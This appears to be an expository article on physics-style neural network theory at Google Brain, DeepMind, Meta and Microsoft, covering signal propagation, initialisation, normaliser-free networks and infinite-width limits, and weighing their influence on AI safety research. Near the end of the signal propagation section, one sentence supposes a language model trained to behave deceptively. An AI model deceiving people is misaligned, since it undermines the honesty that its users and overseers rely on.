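# Physics-style deep learning theory teams in technology companies and their part in AI safety

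## What these teams were and how their influence on safety can be judged

Physics-style deep learning theory studies neural networks with the methods physicists use for systems with very many interacting parts, such as gases and magnets. Deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with several layers, underlies today's language models and image generators. From about 2016, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and some smaller companies employed researchers, many of them trained as physicists, to work out how these networks behave and why training them succeeds or fails. In the same years, and sometimes at the same companies, other researchers began working on AI safety, the effort to prevent harm from AI systems. How closely the two groups were connected is a separate question from whether the theory changed safety research, and both questions need fixed tests.

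### Averages, limits and predictions

Physicists can calculate the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule, using the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates pressure and volume to temperature and the amount of gas. They derive the law for an infinite number of particles, but it accurately describes real, finite amounts of gas. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) recommend the same strategy for neural networks. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes, which is too many to track one by one. The theorist picks a few aggregate quantities, calculates them for an infinitely large network, and checks the results against real networks. Statistical physicists were already analysing simple neural networks in the 1980s, and Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural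 networks' physics roots* (2024) traced modern machine learning back to ideas from statistical mechanics, the physics of large collections of particles.

Computer scientists had mostly asked a different question: how badly could a learning method do? Bahri, Kadmon and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Learning*, give the typical form of the answer:

test error ≤ training error + C/P

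Here P is the number of training examples and C measures how complex a set of functions the network can represent. The inequality is a strong guarantee because it holds with high probability whatever the true function is, but for large networks it often rules out no possible error rate. For example, if C were the number of parameters, a network with a million parameters and 50,000 training examples would have C/P = 20, but an error rate can never exceed 1.

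Physicists gave up the guarantee and calculated the typical error. In a common version of this calculation, one network (the "teacher") labels random inputs and a second (the "student") learns from those labels. The theorist finds the exact average error in the limit where the number of parameters and the number of examples grow together at a fixed ratio. Bahri and colleagues concede that such calculations are hard to carry out for complex modern networks and realistic data. An average can also be accurate without revealing a rare and serious failure, which is a particular problem for safety.

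A simple average description is not guaranteed to exist, but the physicist Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, gave a reason to hope that one does. A theory of N interacting parts in which every possible group has its own interaction strength needs about 2^N numbers. That is roughly as many as there are experiments to predict, so the theory is no more economical than a table of results. If at most k parts can interact at once, the count drops to about N^k. If only neighbours interact, it drops to a multiple of N, and if the strength is also the same everywhere, a handful of constants is enough. Roberts calls this economy sparsity. He reasons that no method can learn from data without structure, so networks that do learn must have some economical description too. This is an argument from analogy, which only calculation and experiment can confirm.

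### A small network

Roberts illustrates his essay with a network that takes an image of two pixels by two. The four pixel values enter a first layer of five neurons, whose outputs pass through two more hidden layers to a single output neuron. Depth is the number of layers, here four, and width is the number of neurons in a layer. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds them up together with one further number, its bias, and passes the total through a fixed curve, the activation function. The first layer alone therefore has 20 weights and 5 biases. For a neuron with N inputs x₁ to x_N, the total before the activation function is

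h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N + b

Training starts from random weights, which is called random initialisation. A loss function then measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. The gradient is the list of slopes of that loss, one for each weight and bias, and it shows which small changes to them would lower the loss fastest. In gradient descent, the computer subtracts from each weight and bias its slope times a small number, the learning rate, and repeats this many times. Before training, engineers must choose hyperparameters such as the learning rate, the depth, the width and the spread of the initial weights. Finding good ones by trial and error takes a great deal of computing.

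Because the weights start out random, a theorist can work out the distribution of the total h. Suppose all four pixels equal 1, the bias is zero, and a coin toss sets each weight to +½ or −½. Then h can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16, which is already roughly bell-shaped. With N pixels and weights of ±1/√N, each term has variance 1/N, so the variance of the total is N × 1/N = 1 for every N. (Without the factor 1/√N, the variance would grow with the width, and the signals in wide layers would become too large.) By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent contributions approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve, whatever the shape of the individual contributions.

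How fast the distribution approaches a Gaussian as the number of pixels, N, grows can be measured by its cumulants. The first two are the mean and the covariance, and all higher ones are zero for a Gaussian. In the coin-toss example, the third cumulant is zero by symmetry and the fourth is −2/N, which is −0.5 for four pixels and −0.0002 for ten thousand.

In deeper layers, the inputs are themselves random. The variance of a second-layer total depends on the average of the squared outputs of the first layer. When the first layer is wide, that average hardly differs from one random draw of the weights to the next, so the second-layer totals are again close to Gaussian. The same argument applies to each later layer. A mean and a table of covariances can therefore replace millions of random weights, and equations give each layer's covariances from those of the layer before.

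The argument covers a randomly initialized network before training. Training makes the weights depend on the data and on one another, so the theorem no longer applies directly. How much of the simplicity survives training became one of the main disputes in the field. In one infinite-width limit, as Simon and colleagues point out, the internal representations barely change, so the network learns no new features.

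Even so, a theory of a network's starting point made predictions that anyone with a computer could check. Dean and Phillips (2017) reproduced four coloured maps of training accuracy over a range of settings in *Google Brain Residency Program*, with dashed lines marking the calculated boundary between networks that train and networks that do not. They described the question behind the work as "whether theoretical calculations can replace large hyperparameter searches". Three years later Bahri and colleagues reported excellent agreement between calculation and experiment across several kinds of network, but wrote that the field was still far from a mature theory that could guide engineering.

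### The companies

Google Brain, Google's deep learning research team, launched a one-year residency in October 2015, and the first residents arrived in June 2016. Google Research's *Highlights from the Google AI Residency Program* (2018) puts that first class at 27 people. Some came from physics. Within seven months, two residents, Samuel Schoenholz and Justin Gilmer, had presented a paper on "mean field" neural networks (the physicist's term for replacing many separate influences by their average) and submitted the longer study from which the coloured maps came. There was a recognisable group by the time of the 2020 review, and five of the review's six authors gave Google Brain as an affiliation.

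DeepMind, founded in 2010, had belonged to Google since 2014, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (2023). It remained a separate laboratory, and its researchers also studied how signals pass through deep networks. At Microsoft Research, Greg Yang and his co-authors worked out how initial weights and learning rates should change with network width, in papers of 2021 and 2022. Facebook AI Research, which became part of Meta AI, announced a book-length theory of finite networks in June 2021. Sho Yaida, who worked at the company, wrote it with Roberts, then at MIT and the software firm Salesforce, and the Princeton mathematician Boris Hanin. Smaller employers included Imbue, an AI start-up with which Simon is affiliated, and NTT Research, a laboratory of the Japanese telecommunications group.

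On 20 April 2023 Google merged Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the merger was meant to bring greater speed, closer collaboration and simpler decisions, and to help build more general AI "safely and responsibly" (Google DeepMind, 2023). Google Research, Brain's former parent, stayed separate and continued to cover algorithms and theory, according to AI News' *Google creates new AI division to challenge OpenAI* (2023). A theorist at Google after that date could therefore belong to either organisation. A physicist at Google DeepMind does not necessarily work on theory or safety. Adam Brown, for example, came to Google from academic physics in 2018 and leads Blueshift, a team that the Aspen Center for Physics' *Meet Our Physicists* describes as working on the scientific and reasoning capabilities of AI.

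The companies gave fairly general reasons for wanting such people. Business Insider's *You don't need to have a computer science degree from Stanford* quotes a member of the Brain team saying that a mixture of perspectives and expertise "can spark creative new ideas". Meta AI's *The Artificial Intelligence (AI) Residency Program* lists physics with finance, linguistics and other fields "ostensibly unrelated to machine learning". These statements show that the companies were open to taking on physicists, but not that they planned to build a physics of AI. Residents also had wide freedom to choose their subjects. On Google Research's *Google AI Residency Program* page, Sam Smith, a resident with a doctorate in theoretical physics, describes "complete control" over his research, which aimed to produce more accurate models in fewer training steps.

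Meta was more specific about what it expected from the theory. Meta AI's *Advancing AI theory with a first-principles understanding of deep neural networks* (2021) compares deep learning to the steam engine, which engineers improved for decades before thermodynamics explained it. It lists the hoped-for benefits as less trial and error, good hyperparameters without any training runs, and perhaps "vastly more powerful AI models", but does not include safety. The commercial reason for such work is clear. A former Brain researcher observes in Modern Descartes' *Why did Google Brain exist?* that work on optimisers and hyperparameter search pays for itself by lowering the computing cost of a given level of performance.

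### Closeness and influence

Alignment work is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and on detecting when they do not. A safety team is a group in a company whose stated task is to reduce harm from AI systems through alignment, robustness to unusual or hostile inputs, interpretability (finding out what happens inside a trained model) or evaluation. At Google DeepMind, for example, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe their AGI Safety and Alignment Team in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* as the company's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. In an earlier account of the team, Anca Dragan listed alignment subteams that included interpretability and scalable oversight (supervising systems on tasks that people cannot easily check), and a separate branch for frontier safety.

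By these definitions, a theory of training is not alignment work merely because safety researchers might one day need it. Simon and colleagues expect that they will, and give safety as one of three reasons for building the theory. They argue that regulators will struggle to govern a technology nobody can clearly describe, and they hope to put interpretability on firmer mathematical foundations. They also compare their own theory to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality to psychology. Alignment is largely concerned with goals, so by their own comparison the theory is the furthest of the three from alignment and would have to contribute to it mostly through interpretability.

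Shared managers, shared staff and joint papers are evidence that a theory team was close to a safety team. A shared manager counts when that person directed the work of both groups. A common chief executive, which every Brain theorist who moved into Google DeepMind gained in 2023, is too remote to mean much. Shared staff are people who worked in both groups, either at the same time or one after the other. Joint papers are the easiest evidence to verify, and they are a stricter test than a common employer. For example, Schoenholz and Chris Olah, later a leading figure in interpretability, both worked at Google Brain. The list of residency papers that Dean and Phillips published in 2017 includes the signal study by Schoenholz and his colleagues and a paper on image generation that Olah co-wrote, but none that Olah wrote with the theorists.

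A theory team's influence on safety needs evidence beyond its closeness to safety researchers, who may ignore a nearby team's work or use papers by people they have never met. A citation is the weakest sign of influence. A result had more influence if an alignment researcher used its equation, measurement or procedure and could not have done the same work without it. It had the most influence if it led a company to train, test, monitor or release a model differently, or led a safety team to take up or drop a line of research. The same scale applies to ordinary engineering. Bahri and colleagues claim "a useful prescriptive role" for signal theory in the choice of initial weights and network designs, which would be the strongest kind of influence, but on training rather than safety. They were also largely judging their own group's work, so the claim needs support from the engineers who made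 those choices.

Their review also shows that a citation can be weak evidence of influence. It mentions adversarial examples, inputs with small alterations that cause a model to err, which are a recognised safety problem. They appear in one clause, with a single reference, in a list of subjects on which signal theory has "yielded insight", alongside weight compression and graph division. The clause does not explain the insight or indicate that anyone used it to build a more robust model, yet a citation count would include it as a link between the theory and safety. Authors cite earlier work to outline a field's history, acknowledge related research or disagree, and the reference looks the same in each case. Simon and colleagues, for example, cite the review as one of several works in the history of their field.

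Safety researchers also look beyond citations when they judge their own influence. Shah and Farquhar open the highlights of their 2026 summary with a claim to have shifted the field's beliefs about chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes on the way to an answer. They rightly call this their impression, because a change in researchers' beliefs is hard to trace to a single cause. The influence of physics-style theory is also hard to trace. A theorist who moves to a safety team brings habits of calculation that don't appear in reference lists, and companies rarely publish the reasons for their internal decisions. The lack of a public trace is therefore weaker evidence against influence than a documented change of method is for it.

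## Signal propagation at Google Brain and DeepMind

Signal propagation is the part of the theory most likely to have led to a documented change in method, because engineers can use the numbers from its equations before training starts. It describes how the size and similarity of inputs, and the size of gradients, change from layer to layer in a randomly initialised network. Small changes compound with depth. If every layer reduces the gradient by a tenth, the gradient is about 38,000 times smaller after passing back through 100 layers, and the earliest layers barely learn.

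By 2016 engineers already had remedies for this. Skip connections carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output, so part of the signal always gets through unchanged. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's signals during training. Both worked well, but engineers could not calculate in advance how deep a network without them could be.

### Equations for size and similarity

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues derived the basic equations at Stanford University and Google Brain in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016). They wanted to explain why deep networks can compute more complicated functions than shallow ones. Their network has n neurons in each layer, and every neuron receives the outputs of all the neurons in the previous layer. The weights and biases are random draws from Gaussians with mean zero, with variance s/n for the weights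 and v for the biases.

Let q be the average squared total entering the neurons of one layer. In a wide layer those totals follow a bell curve, so each one behaves like √q × z, where z is a random number from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The activation function φ turns it into φ(√q z). A neuron in the next layer adds up n such outputs, each multiplied by an independent weight of variance s/n. When the sum is squared, the cross terms average to zero, and the n squared terms contribute n × s/n = s times the average squared output. With the bias variance added, the result is

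q_next = s × E[φ(√q z)²] + v

where E means the average over z. Repeating the calculation gives the size of the signal at any depth without simulating a single weight. Take tanh, an S-shaped activation function that levels off at −1 and 1, and set the biases to zero. If s is below 1, every signal shrinks towards zero. If s is above 1, small signals grow and large ones shrink until q settles at a fixed value, q*. In simulated networks with 1,000 neurons per layer, Poole and colleagues found that q followed the equation closely and often settled within four layers.

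The similarity of two inputs needs its own equation. Suppose both signals have settled at q*, and let c be the correlation between their totals, which is 1 for identical inputs and 0 for unrelated ones. Then

c_next = (s × E[φ(u₁)φ(u₂)] + v) / q*

where u₁ and u₂ are Gaussian with variance q* and correlation c. Identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 always solves the equation. The fate of two inputs that are almost identical depends on the slope of the equation at that point:

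χ = s × E[φ′(√q* z)²]

Here φ′ is the slope of the activation function. The activation function multiplies a small change in a layer's totals by φ′, and the random weights then multiply the average square of the result by s. So χ is the average factor by which one layer multiplies the squared size of a small change.

When χ is below 1, nearby inputs converge, and a deep enough network gives almost the same output for every image. Poole and colleagues call this the ordered phase. When χ is above 1, nearby inputs move apart, and the network is in the chaotic phase. Correlations took about 20 layers to settle, much longer than sizes did.

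Poole and colleagues saw chaos as an advantage in this first paper. A circle of inputs becomes an increasingly tangled curve as it passes through a chaotic network, and its total curvature grows exponentially with depth but not with width. They proved that no shallow network can compute such functions efficiently. But they were describing random networks, and a network that can represent a complicated function may still be impossible to train.

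### How deep a network can train

*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016), the study behind Google Brain's coloured accuracy maps, applied the factor χ to gradients. Backpropagation calculates gradients from the last layer backwards, multiplying at each layer by the weights and activation-function slopes from the forward pass. In a network of constant width, the average squared gradient therefore changes by the same factor χ at every layer. Gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase. Critical initialisation means choosing the random weights so that χ = 1, which prevents both.

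The derivation treats the weights in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass, although they are the same weights. Schoenholz and colleagues tested this approximation on networks of 240 layers with 300 neurons each. Gradients grew or shrank exponentially over many orders of magnitude, at close to the predicted rates. The measurements departed from the theory near χ = 1, which the researchers attributed mainly to the networks' finite width. Theorists at Meta later studied the effects of finite width.

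The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a very common activation function, gives the simplest example. It leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope is therefore 1 for half of the totals and 0 for the other half, so the average squared slope is ½ and

χ = s/2

The critical value is s = 2. With s = 1.8, each layer multiplies squared gradients by 0.9, so 50 layers multiply them by 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. With s = 2.2, 50 layers multiply them by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. Raising s by about 22%, from 1.8 to 2.2, therefore makes the squared gradients after 50 layers nearly 23,000 times larger.

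Schoenholz and colleagues left ReLU out of their framework because its size equation does not always settle to a fixed value. Without biases, each layer also multiplies q by s/2, so the signal grows without limit when s is above 2. Even in the critical ReLU network, two inputs that start with a correlation of 0 have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. The correlation then approaches 1 more slowly than exponentially, but very deep ReLU networks still lose the differences between their inputs, a problem that DeepMind's researchers later had to deal with.

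For networks with a settled signal size, the theory also predicts how far information travels. In the ordered phase, the gap between c and 1 shrinks by a factor of χ per layer, so after L layers it has shrunk by

χ^L = e^(−L/ξ), where ξ = −1/ln χ

The depth scale ξ is about 9.5 layers when χ = 0.9, about 99.5 layers when χ = 0.99, and infinite when χ = 1. (In the chaotic phase, a similar formula uses the slope at the correlation where the signals settle.) Schoenholz and colleagues found that networks trained when their depth was no more than about 6ξ, which is 57 layers in the first case and almost 600 in the second. At that limit, the differences between inputs have shrunk by a factor of e⁶, or about 400. The researchers could not explain why the limit was about 6ξ.

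They tested the prediction on networks of 10 to 300 layers, with s between 1 and 4, using handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) and small colour photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10). The boundary between success and failure stayed in about the same place when they changed the data, the length of training or the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights). But success here meant fitting the training examples. The networks that reached 100% accuracy on these examples scored 98% on new digits and only 55% on new photographs. They also chose their learning rates by searching over a grid of values, so the theory replaced only part of the hyperparameter search.

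Dropout was a stronger test of the theory, because the theory predicted something not already widely known. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. Two copies of the same image then become less alike as they pass through slightly different networks, so no choice of weights keeps c at 1 and the critical point disappears. The calculation predicted a finite depth limit for any amount of dropout. In the experiments, switching off just 1% of the neurons limited trainable networks to about 100 layers.

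### Dynamical isometry and the 10,000-layer network

Setting χ to 1 controls only the average squared amount by which a network stretches small changes to its input. If an input can change in 100 independent directions, a network could stretch one of them tenfold and flatten the other 99 to nothing. The average squared stretch would be 100/100 = 1, but the network would lose nearly all the information about its input. Dynamical isometry is the stronger condition that all the stretch factors are close to 1. These factors are the singular values of the input-output Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output changes with each input.

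Gaussian weights cannot meet this condition in a deep network, but orthogonal matrices can because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. The activation function must also have a slope close to 1, which tanh has when its inputs are small. ReLU does not meet this requirement because its slope is zero for half of its inputs.

In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (2018), Xiao, Bahri and colleagues, all at Google Brain, extended the idea from fully connected networks to convolutional ones, then the usual design for images. A convolutional layer slides small filters, typically three pixels by three, across an image and computes several numbers, called channels, at each position. The team found the same boundary between order and chaos as in fully connected networks. They also found a problem specific to images, which arises when the initial weights are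 spread evenly over a filter's nine positions. Each layer then averages neighbouring pixels, and after many layers only spatially uniform patterns survive.

Their remedy, Delta-Orthogonal initialisation, places an orthogonal matrix at the centre of the filter and zeros at the other eight positions, so at the start of training each layer passes on the information at every position without blurring it. Training can later give the other filter positions non-zero weights.

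The team used this method to train plain convolutional networks, with tanh but without skip connections or batch normalisation, at depths of up to 10,000 layers. The deepest reached 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10. Deeper networks did not need more passes through the training data, although each pass took more computing. Orthogonal weights made training much faster. A 4,000-layer network on MNIST reached 95% accuracy after 10,000 training steps with orthogonal weights, but was still below 60% after 90,000 steps with Gaussian weights. Removing the blur also improved accuracy, as a 2,048-layer network with orthogonal weights spread evenly over the filter reached only about 70% on CIFAR-10.

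These results are strong evidence that the theory had identified what stops plain networks from training at great depth, but weak evidence that such networks are worth building. Xiao and colleagues reported that test accuracy stopped improving beyond tens or hundreds of layers. To save computation, they reduced the images to a low resolution early in their very deep networks. A 50-layer network without that reduction scored 89.9% on CIFAR-10, well above the 10,000-layer one. They concluded that skip connections and batch normalisation probably help networks learn better functions, as well as making training possible.

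### Why batch normalisation makes gradients explode

Batch normalisation was harder to analyse because it makes the signal from one training example depend on the others processed in the same batch. For each neuron, the computer subtracts the batch's average total from each example's total, then divides by the standard deviation. This keeps the size of the signal the same in every layer. The method's inventors conjectured in 2015 that it might also keep the stretch factors close to 1.

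Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* that batch normalisation itself makes gradients grow exponentially with depth in randomly initialised networks without skip connections. Greg Yang was at Microsoft and his four co-authors were at Google Brain.

A short calculation gives the rate for ReLU and large batches. After normalisation, the totals have mean 0 and variance 1. ReLU turns them into outputs with an average square of ½ and a mean of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Their variance is the average square minus the squared mean:

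½ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341

The next normalisation removes the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which multiplies the square of any small change by 1/0.341. ReLU has already halved that square. The net factor per layer is

0.5 / 0.341 ≈ 1.467

which agrees with the exact value of π/(π − 1) in the paper. Over 50 layers, squared gradients grow about 200 million times. Changing the variance of the initial weights has no effect, because the normalisation divides it out again.

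No other activation function removes the explosion. A linear one, which leaves its input unchanged, comes closest, with a factor of (B − 2)/(B − 3) per layer for batches of B examples. For B = 64, that is about 1.016, which compounds to a little over 2 across 50 layers. Yang and colleagues could therefore train deeper networks by starting them close to linear, but depth was still limited.

They illustrated the cause with two batches of 64 examples that differed in only one example. The network's representations of the two batches grew less alike with each layer until they were effectively unrelated. This is the chaotic phase again, but for whole batches.

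The result covers the start of training. After a single training step, the gradients became far more even across the layers, provided that they had not been large enough to cause numerical errors. This was enough for shallower networks to train normally. Theorists continued to work on the problem, and *Towards Training Without Depth Limits* (2023) presented a form of batch normalisation that avoids gradient explosion.

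Engineers were nevertheless using batch normalisation in networks with hundreds of layers, which worked because those networks had skip connections. These residual networks are stacks of blocks, each of which adds the output of a branch of layers to the signal on the skip path. That signal grows from block to block, while batch normalisation keeps each branch's contribution at a fixed size. At the start of training, deep blocks therefore pass on their input nearly unchanged, and gradients can travel back along the skip path. Soham De and Samuel Smith published this explanation in 2020 and learned from it what a replacement for batch normalisation would have to do.

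### DeepMind's networks without normalisation

DeepMind had practical reasons to want a replacement. Batch normalisation uses memory and time, works badly with small batches, behaves differently in training and in use, and often causes programming errors. Brock, De and Smith (2021), in *Characterizing signal propagation to close the performance gap in unnormalized ResNets*, designed a residual network that imitates its effect on the signal. Each block computes

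x_next = x + α f(x/β)

where x is the signal on the skip path and f is the branch. The designers choose the initial weights so that f preserves variance. They set β to the expected standard deviation of x, which they calculate in advance, so the branch always receives a signal of variance 1. Each block then adds α² to the variance on the skip path. If α = 0.2 and the variance starts at 1, it reaches 2 after 25 blocks.

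This was not enough for ReLU networks. The team plotted the mean and variance of the signals at each depth of a 600-layer network and found that the mean grew rapidly. ReLU outputs are never negative, so their mean is positive. A neuron's incoming weights are drawn from a distribution with mean zero, but their actual average is slightly above or below zero. Multiplying these weights by outputs with a positive mean produces an offset that is nearly the same for every image. The offsets accumulate with depth and make different inputs look alike, as happens in the critical ReLU network, where correlations rise.

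Scaled Weight Standardisation removes the offset. Throughout training, it subtracts the mean from each neuron's incoming weights, then divides them by their standard deviation and by √N, where N is the number of those weights. It then multiplies them by a constant that depends on the activation function. For ReLU, the square of this constant is 1/0.341, the same number that appears in the batch normalisation calculation. A plain stack of these layers would therefore have the same exploding gradients, but the skip path and a small α limit the growth.

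With these changes, the signal plots almost matched those of a batch-normalised network. Brock and colleagues reported that their networks were at least as accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, as batch-normalised residual networks up to 288 layers deep. But their networks performed worse than batch-normalised ones with batches of 4,096 images or more, and training failed when the team strongly altered the training images to add variety.

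A month later, the same researchers and Karen Simonyan addressed both problems in *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (Brock, De and colleagues, 2021), which introduced adaptive gradient clipping. This technique compares the size of each neuron's gradient with the size of the neuron's weights. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, such as 0.01, it scales the gradient down until the ratio equals the threshold. The resulting image classifiers, called NFNets, set a record of 86.5% on ImageNet for models trained without extra data. The paper mainly compared them with EfficientNet, then the leading family of image classifiers.

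| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Parameters (millions) | Operations (billions) | Time per training step on a TPU (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.7% | 66.0 | 37.0 | 1,397 |
| NFNet-F1 | 84.7% | 132.6 | 35.5 | 159 |
| NFNet-F5 | 86.0% | 377.2 | 289.8 | 1,399 |
| NFNet-F6 with an improved optimiser | 86.5% | 438.4 | 377.3 | 2,774 |

NFNet-F1 matched the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7 and, in tests by Brock and colleagues, trained 8.7 times faster. Signal propagation theory accounts for only a small part of that speedup. When the researchers put batch normalisation back into their design, training became 20% to 40% slower and accuracy fell slightly. Even at 40% slower, NFNet-F1 would have taken about 222 milliseconds per step, still six times faster than EfficientNet-B7. Most of the speedup came from choosing layers that run efficiently on existing chips, in exchange for twice as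 many parameters.

Similarly, most of NFNet-F1's gain in accuracy came from three methods of altering the training images, which raised it from 82.2% to 84.7%. The changes to the layers had raised it from 81.7% to 82.2%. Removing normalisation did more for stability and for transfer to new data. The two largest versions tested with batch normalisation did not train stably. When the team trained the networks on 300 million labelled images and then adapted them to ImageNet, those without normalisation beat their batch-normalised counterparts in every comparison, usually by about one percentage point. The best NFNet reached 89.2%.

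### Removing the skip connections

The NFNets still relied on skip connections. Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021) tried to remove those as well in *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*. Five DeepMind researchers wrote the paper with two Google theorists, Samuel Schoenholz and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. Sohl-Dickstein had co-written the 2016 papers on signal equations and depth limits, the 10,000-layer study and the analysis of batch normalisation.

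Martens and colleagues' method, Deep Kernel Shaping, starts from the correlation equation for the whole network, which gives the similarity of two outputs as a function of the similarity of their inputs. In a deep plain network this function is usually almost flat, so the outputs are about equally similar whether or not the inputs are alike. Martens and colleagues argue that such a network must either train very slowly or generalise badly. They support the argument with the neural tangent kernel, which other Google theorists had used to study how wide networks train. The kernel measures how a training step on one input changes the output for another.

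The engineer first sets targets for the value of the network's correlation function for unrelated inputs and its slope for identical ones. These two numbers limit how far the function can depart from a straight line. Using a formula that accounts for the network's depth and connections, the engineer then converts these into targets for each layer. To meet them, the engineer scales and shifts the input and output of the activation function, using the same constants in every layer. A further condition prevents the network from starting too close to linear, because the weights of a nearly linear network would have to move very far before it could learn anything complicated. For convolutional layers, the method uses filters that start with non-zero weights only at the centre, as in the 10,000-layer network.

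The transformed network can represent the same functions as the original, and the method works even for activation functions that normally train badly. On ImageNet, Martens and colleagues used ordinary gradient descent to train residual networks without normalisation about as fast as standard ones. Networks without skip connections are easier to analyse, but they reached similar speeds only with a stronger optimiser, such as K-FAC, which uses estimates of the loss function's curvature and needs extra computation at each step. K-FAC was not sufficient without the new method, even when combined with earlier initialisation methods. Accuracy on new images was slightly lower than for standard networks.

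Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use self-attention, an operation in which each word's representation draws on those of other words. This posed a further difficulty because self-attention with random weights tends to average over the words. *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023) extended DeepMind's approach to transformers by modifying self-attention so that signals pass through it faithfully without skip connections.

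### What came from the theory

The most widely used critical setting is He initialisation, named after the computer scientist Kaiming He, which sets s = 2 for ReLU networks. It dates from 2015, a year before the papers by Poole and Schoenholz, and rests on a simpler calculation of variances. Schoenholz and colleagues credited Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio with exploring initialisation near the edge of chaos in 2010. Batch normalisation and residual networks also predate the theory. In these cases the theorists explained choices that engineers had already made, which weakens the claim in the 2020 review by Bahri and colleagues that signal theory had a prescriptive role in choosing initial weights.

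The depth limit away from the critical point, the effect of dropout and Delta-Orthogonal initialisation were new results that came from the equations. Google's software library TensorFlow included an initialiser for the related orthogonal filters, so its users could apply that part of the work without reading the theory. DeepMind's normaliser-free block is the clearest case of the theory influencing design. Its designers calculated β from a variance equation and found the growing mean by plotting the quantities that the theory tracks. They corrected it by adapting an existing technique, Weight Standardisation.

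The team designed much of the rest of the NFNets by trial and error. They chose the number and width of the layers through a manual search. They had a theoretical reason to compare gradients with weights, but they clipped gradients neuron by neuron rather than layer by layer because that worked better in experiments. DeepMind published the code.

Little of this work replaced the standard parts of transformers. Language models had already switched from batch normalisation to other forms of normalisation, partly because batch normalisation can leak information between the examples in a batch. The openly documented language models of 2025 still combined normalisation with skip connections. The theory helps explain why networks with that combination train well, but the transformer's designers had adopted it by 2017 without needing Deep Kernel Shaping or the normaliser-free block.

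The influence on safety is weaker still. Schoenholz and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues, and Brock and colleagues, who designed the NFNets, wrote about trainable depth, accuracy and speed, and do not give safety as an aim. Yang and colleagues hoped to make network design "less of a black box", by which they meant that engineers should be able to choose hyperparameters deliberately. Their equations cover only the initial weights. If two language models started from the same critical initialisation but were trained on different examples, one could behave honestly and the other deceptively. To tell them apart, an alignment researcher would need a theory of what changes during training.

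## Infinitely wide networks at Google Brain

Theorists at Google Brain found an exact account of how infinitely wide networks train. The infinite-width limit is the simplified behaviour that a network approaches as the number of neurons in each layer grows without bound. Before training, an infinitely wide network's outputs follow a Gaussian process, a distribution that statisticians already understood well. During training, gradient descent changes the outputs as if the network were a linear function of its weights. The account can be exact because almost nothing inside the network changes during training, and this lack of change also became the main objection to the account.

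### Untrained networks as Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Its mean, which is zero here, and its kernel determine it completely. The kernel K(x, x′) measures how closely related two inputs x and x′ are. Here it is the covariance between the network's outputs for x and x′ across random draws of the weights.

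Radford Neal of the University of Toronto showed in 1994 that a random network with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process as it widens. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended the result to any depth. If the totals in one layer follow a Gaussian process, so do those in the next, and the signal propagation equations for size and similarity give its kernel. Schoenholz and Sohl-Dickstein, who had worked on signal propagation theory, were among Lee's co-authors. In the paper's main derivation, the layers widen one after another. At about the same time, Matthews, Hron and colleagues treated layers that widen together in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

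The Google team used the kernel to make predictions. Bayesian inference starts with a probability distribution over functions and updates it to fit the training data. For a Gaussian process, this update takes only matrix arithmetic. Suppose the outputs for a training input and a new input each have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. If the correct output for the training input is 1, the prediction for the new input is 0.8, with variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. For an unrelated input, with covariance 0, the prediction stays at 0 and the variance at 1. This method requires no weight training, and the variance measures the uncertainty of each prediction.

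Lee and colleagues compared the Gaussian process with trained fully connected networks in 12 tests, varying the data set, the activation function and the number of training examples. The Gaussian process was more accurate in 11 of them. With 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and ReLU, it scored 55.7%, against 53.1% for the best trained network. Both scores are low because fully connected networks are poorly suited to photographs. The best settings lay close to the boundary between order and chaos, as signal propagation theory predicts.

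The uncertainty estimates also worked. When the team sorted the test images by predicted error and averaged the errors in groups of 100, the actual error closely followed the prediction.

### Training as a linear problem

Engineers train networks by gradient descent, not Bayesian inference, and gradient descent has a kernel of its own. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced it at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne and Imperial College London. For a network with one output f and parameters θ₁, θ₂ and so on, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) is

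Θ(x, x′) = Σ_p (∂f(x)/∂θ_p) × (∂f(x′)/∂θ_p)

where the sum runs over all the parameters. Suppose the output for x′ is too low by an amount r. With squared loss, a training step on x′ raises each parameter by η × r × ∂f(x′)/∂θ_p, where η is the learning rate. Each of these changes moves the output for x by ∂f(x)/∂θ_p times as much. Added together, they raise the output for x by η × r × Θ(x, x′).

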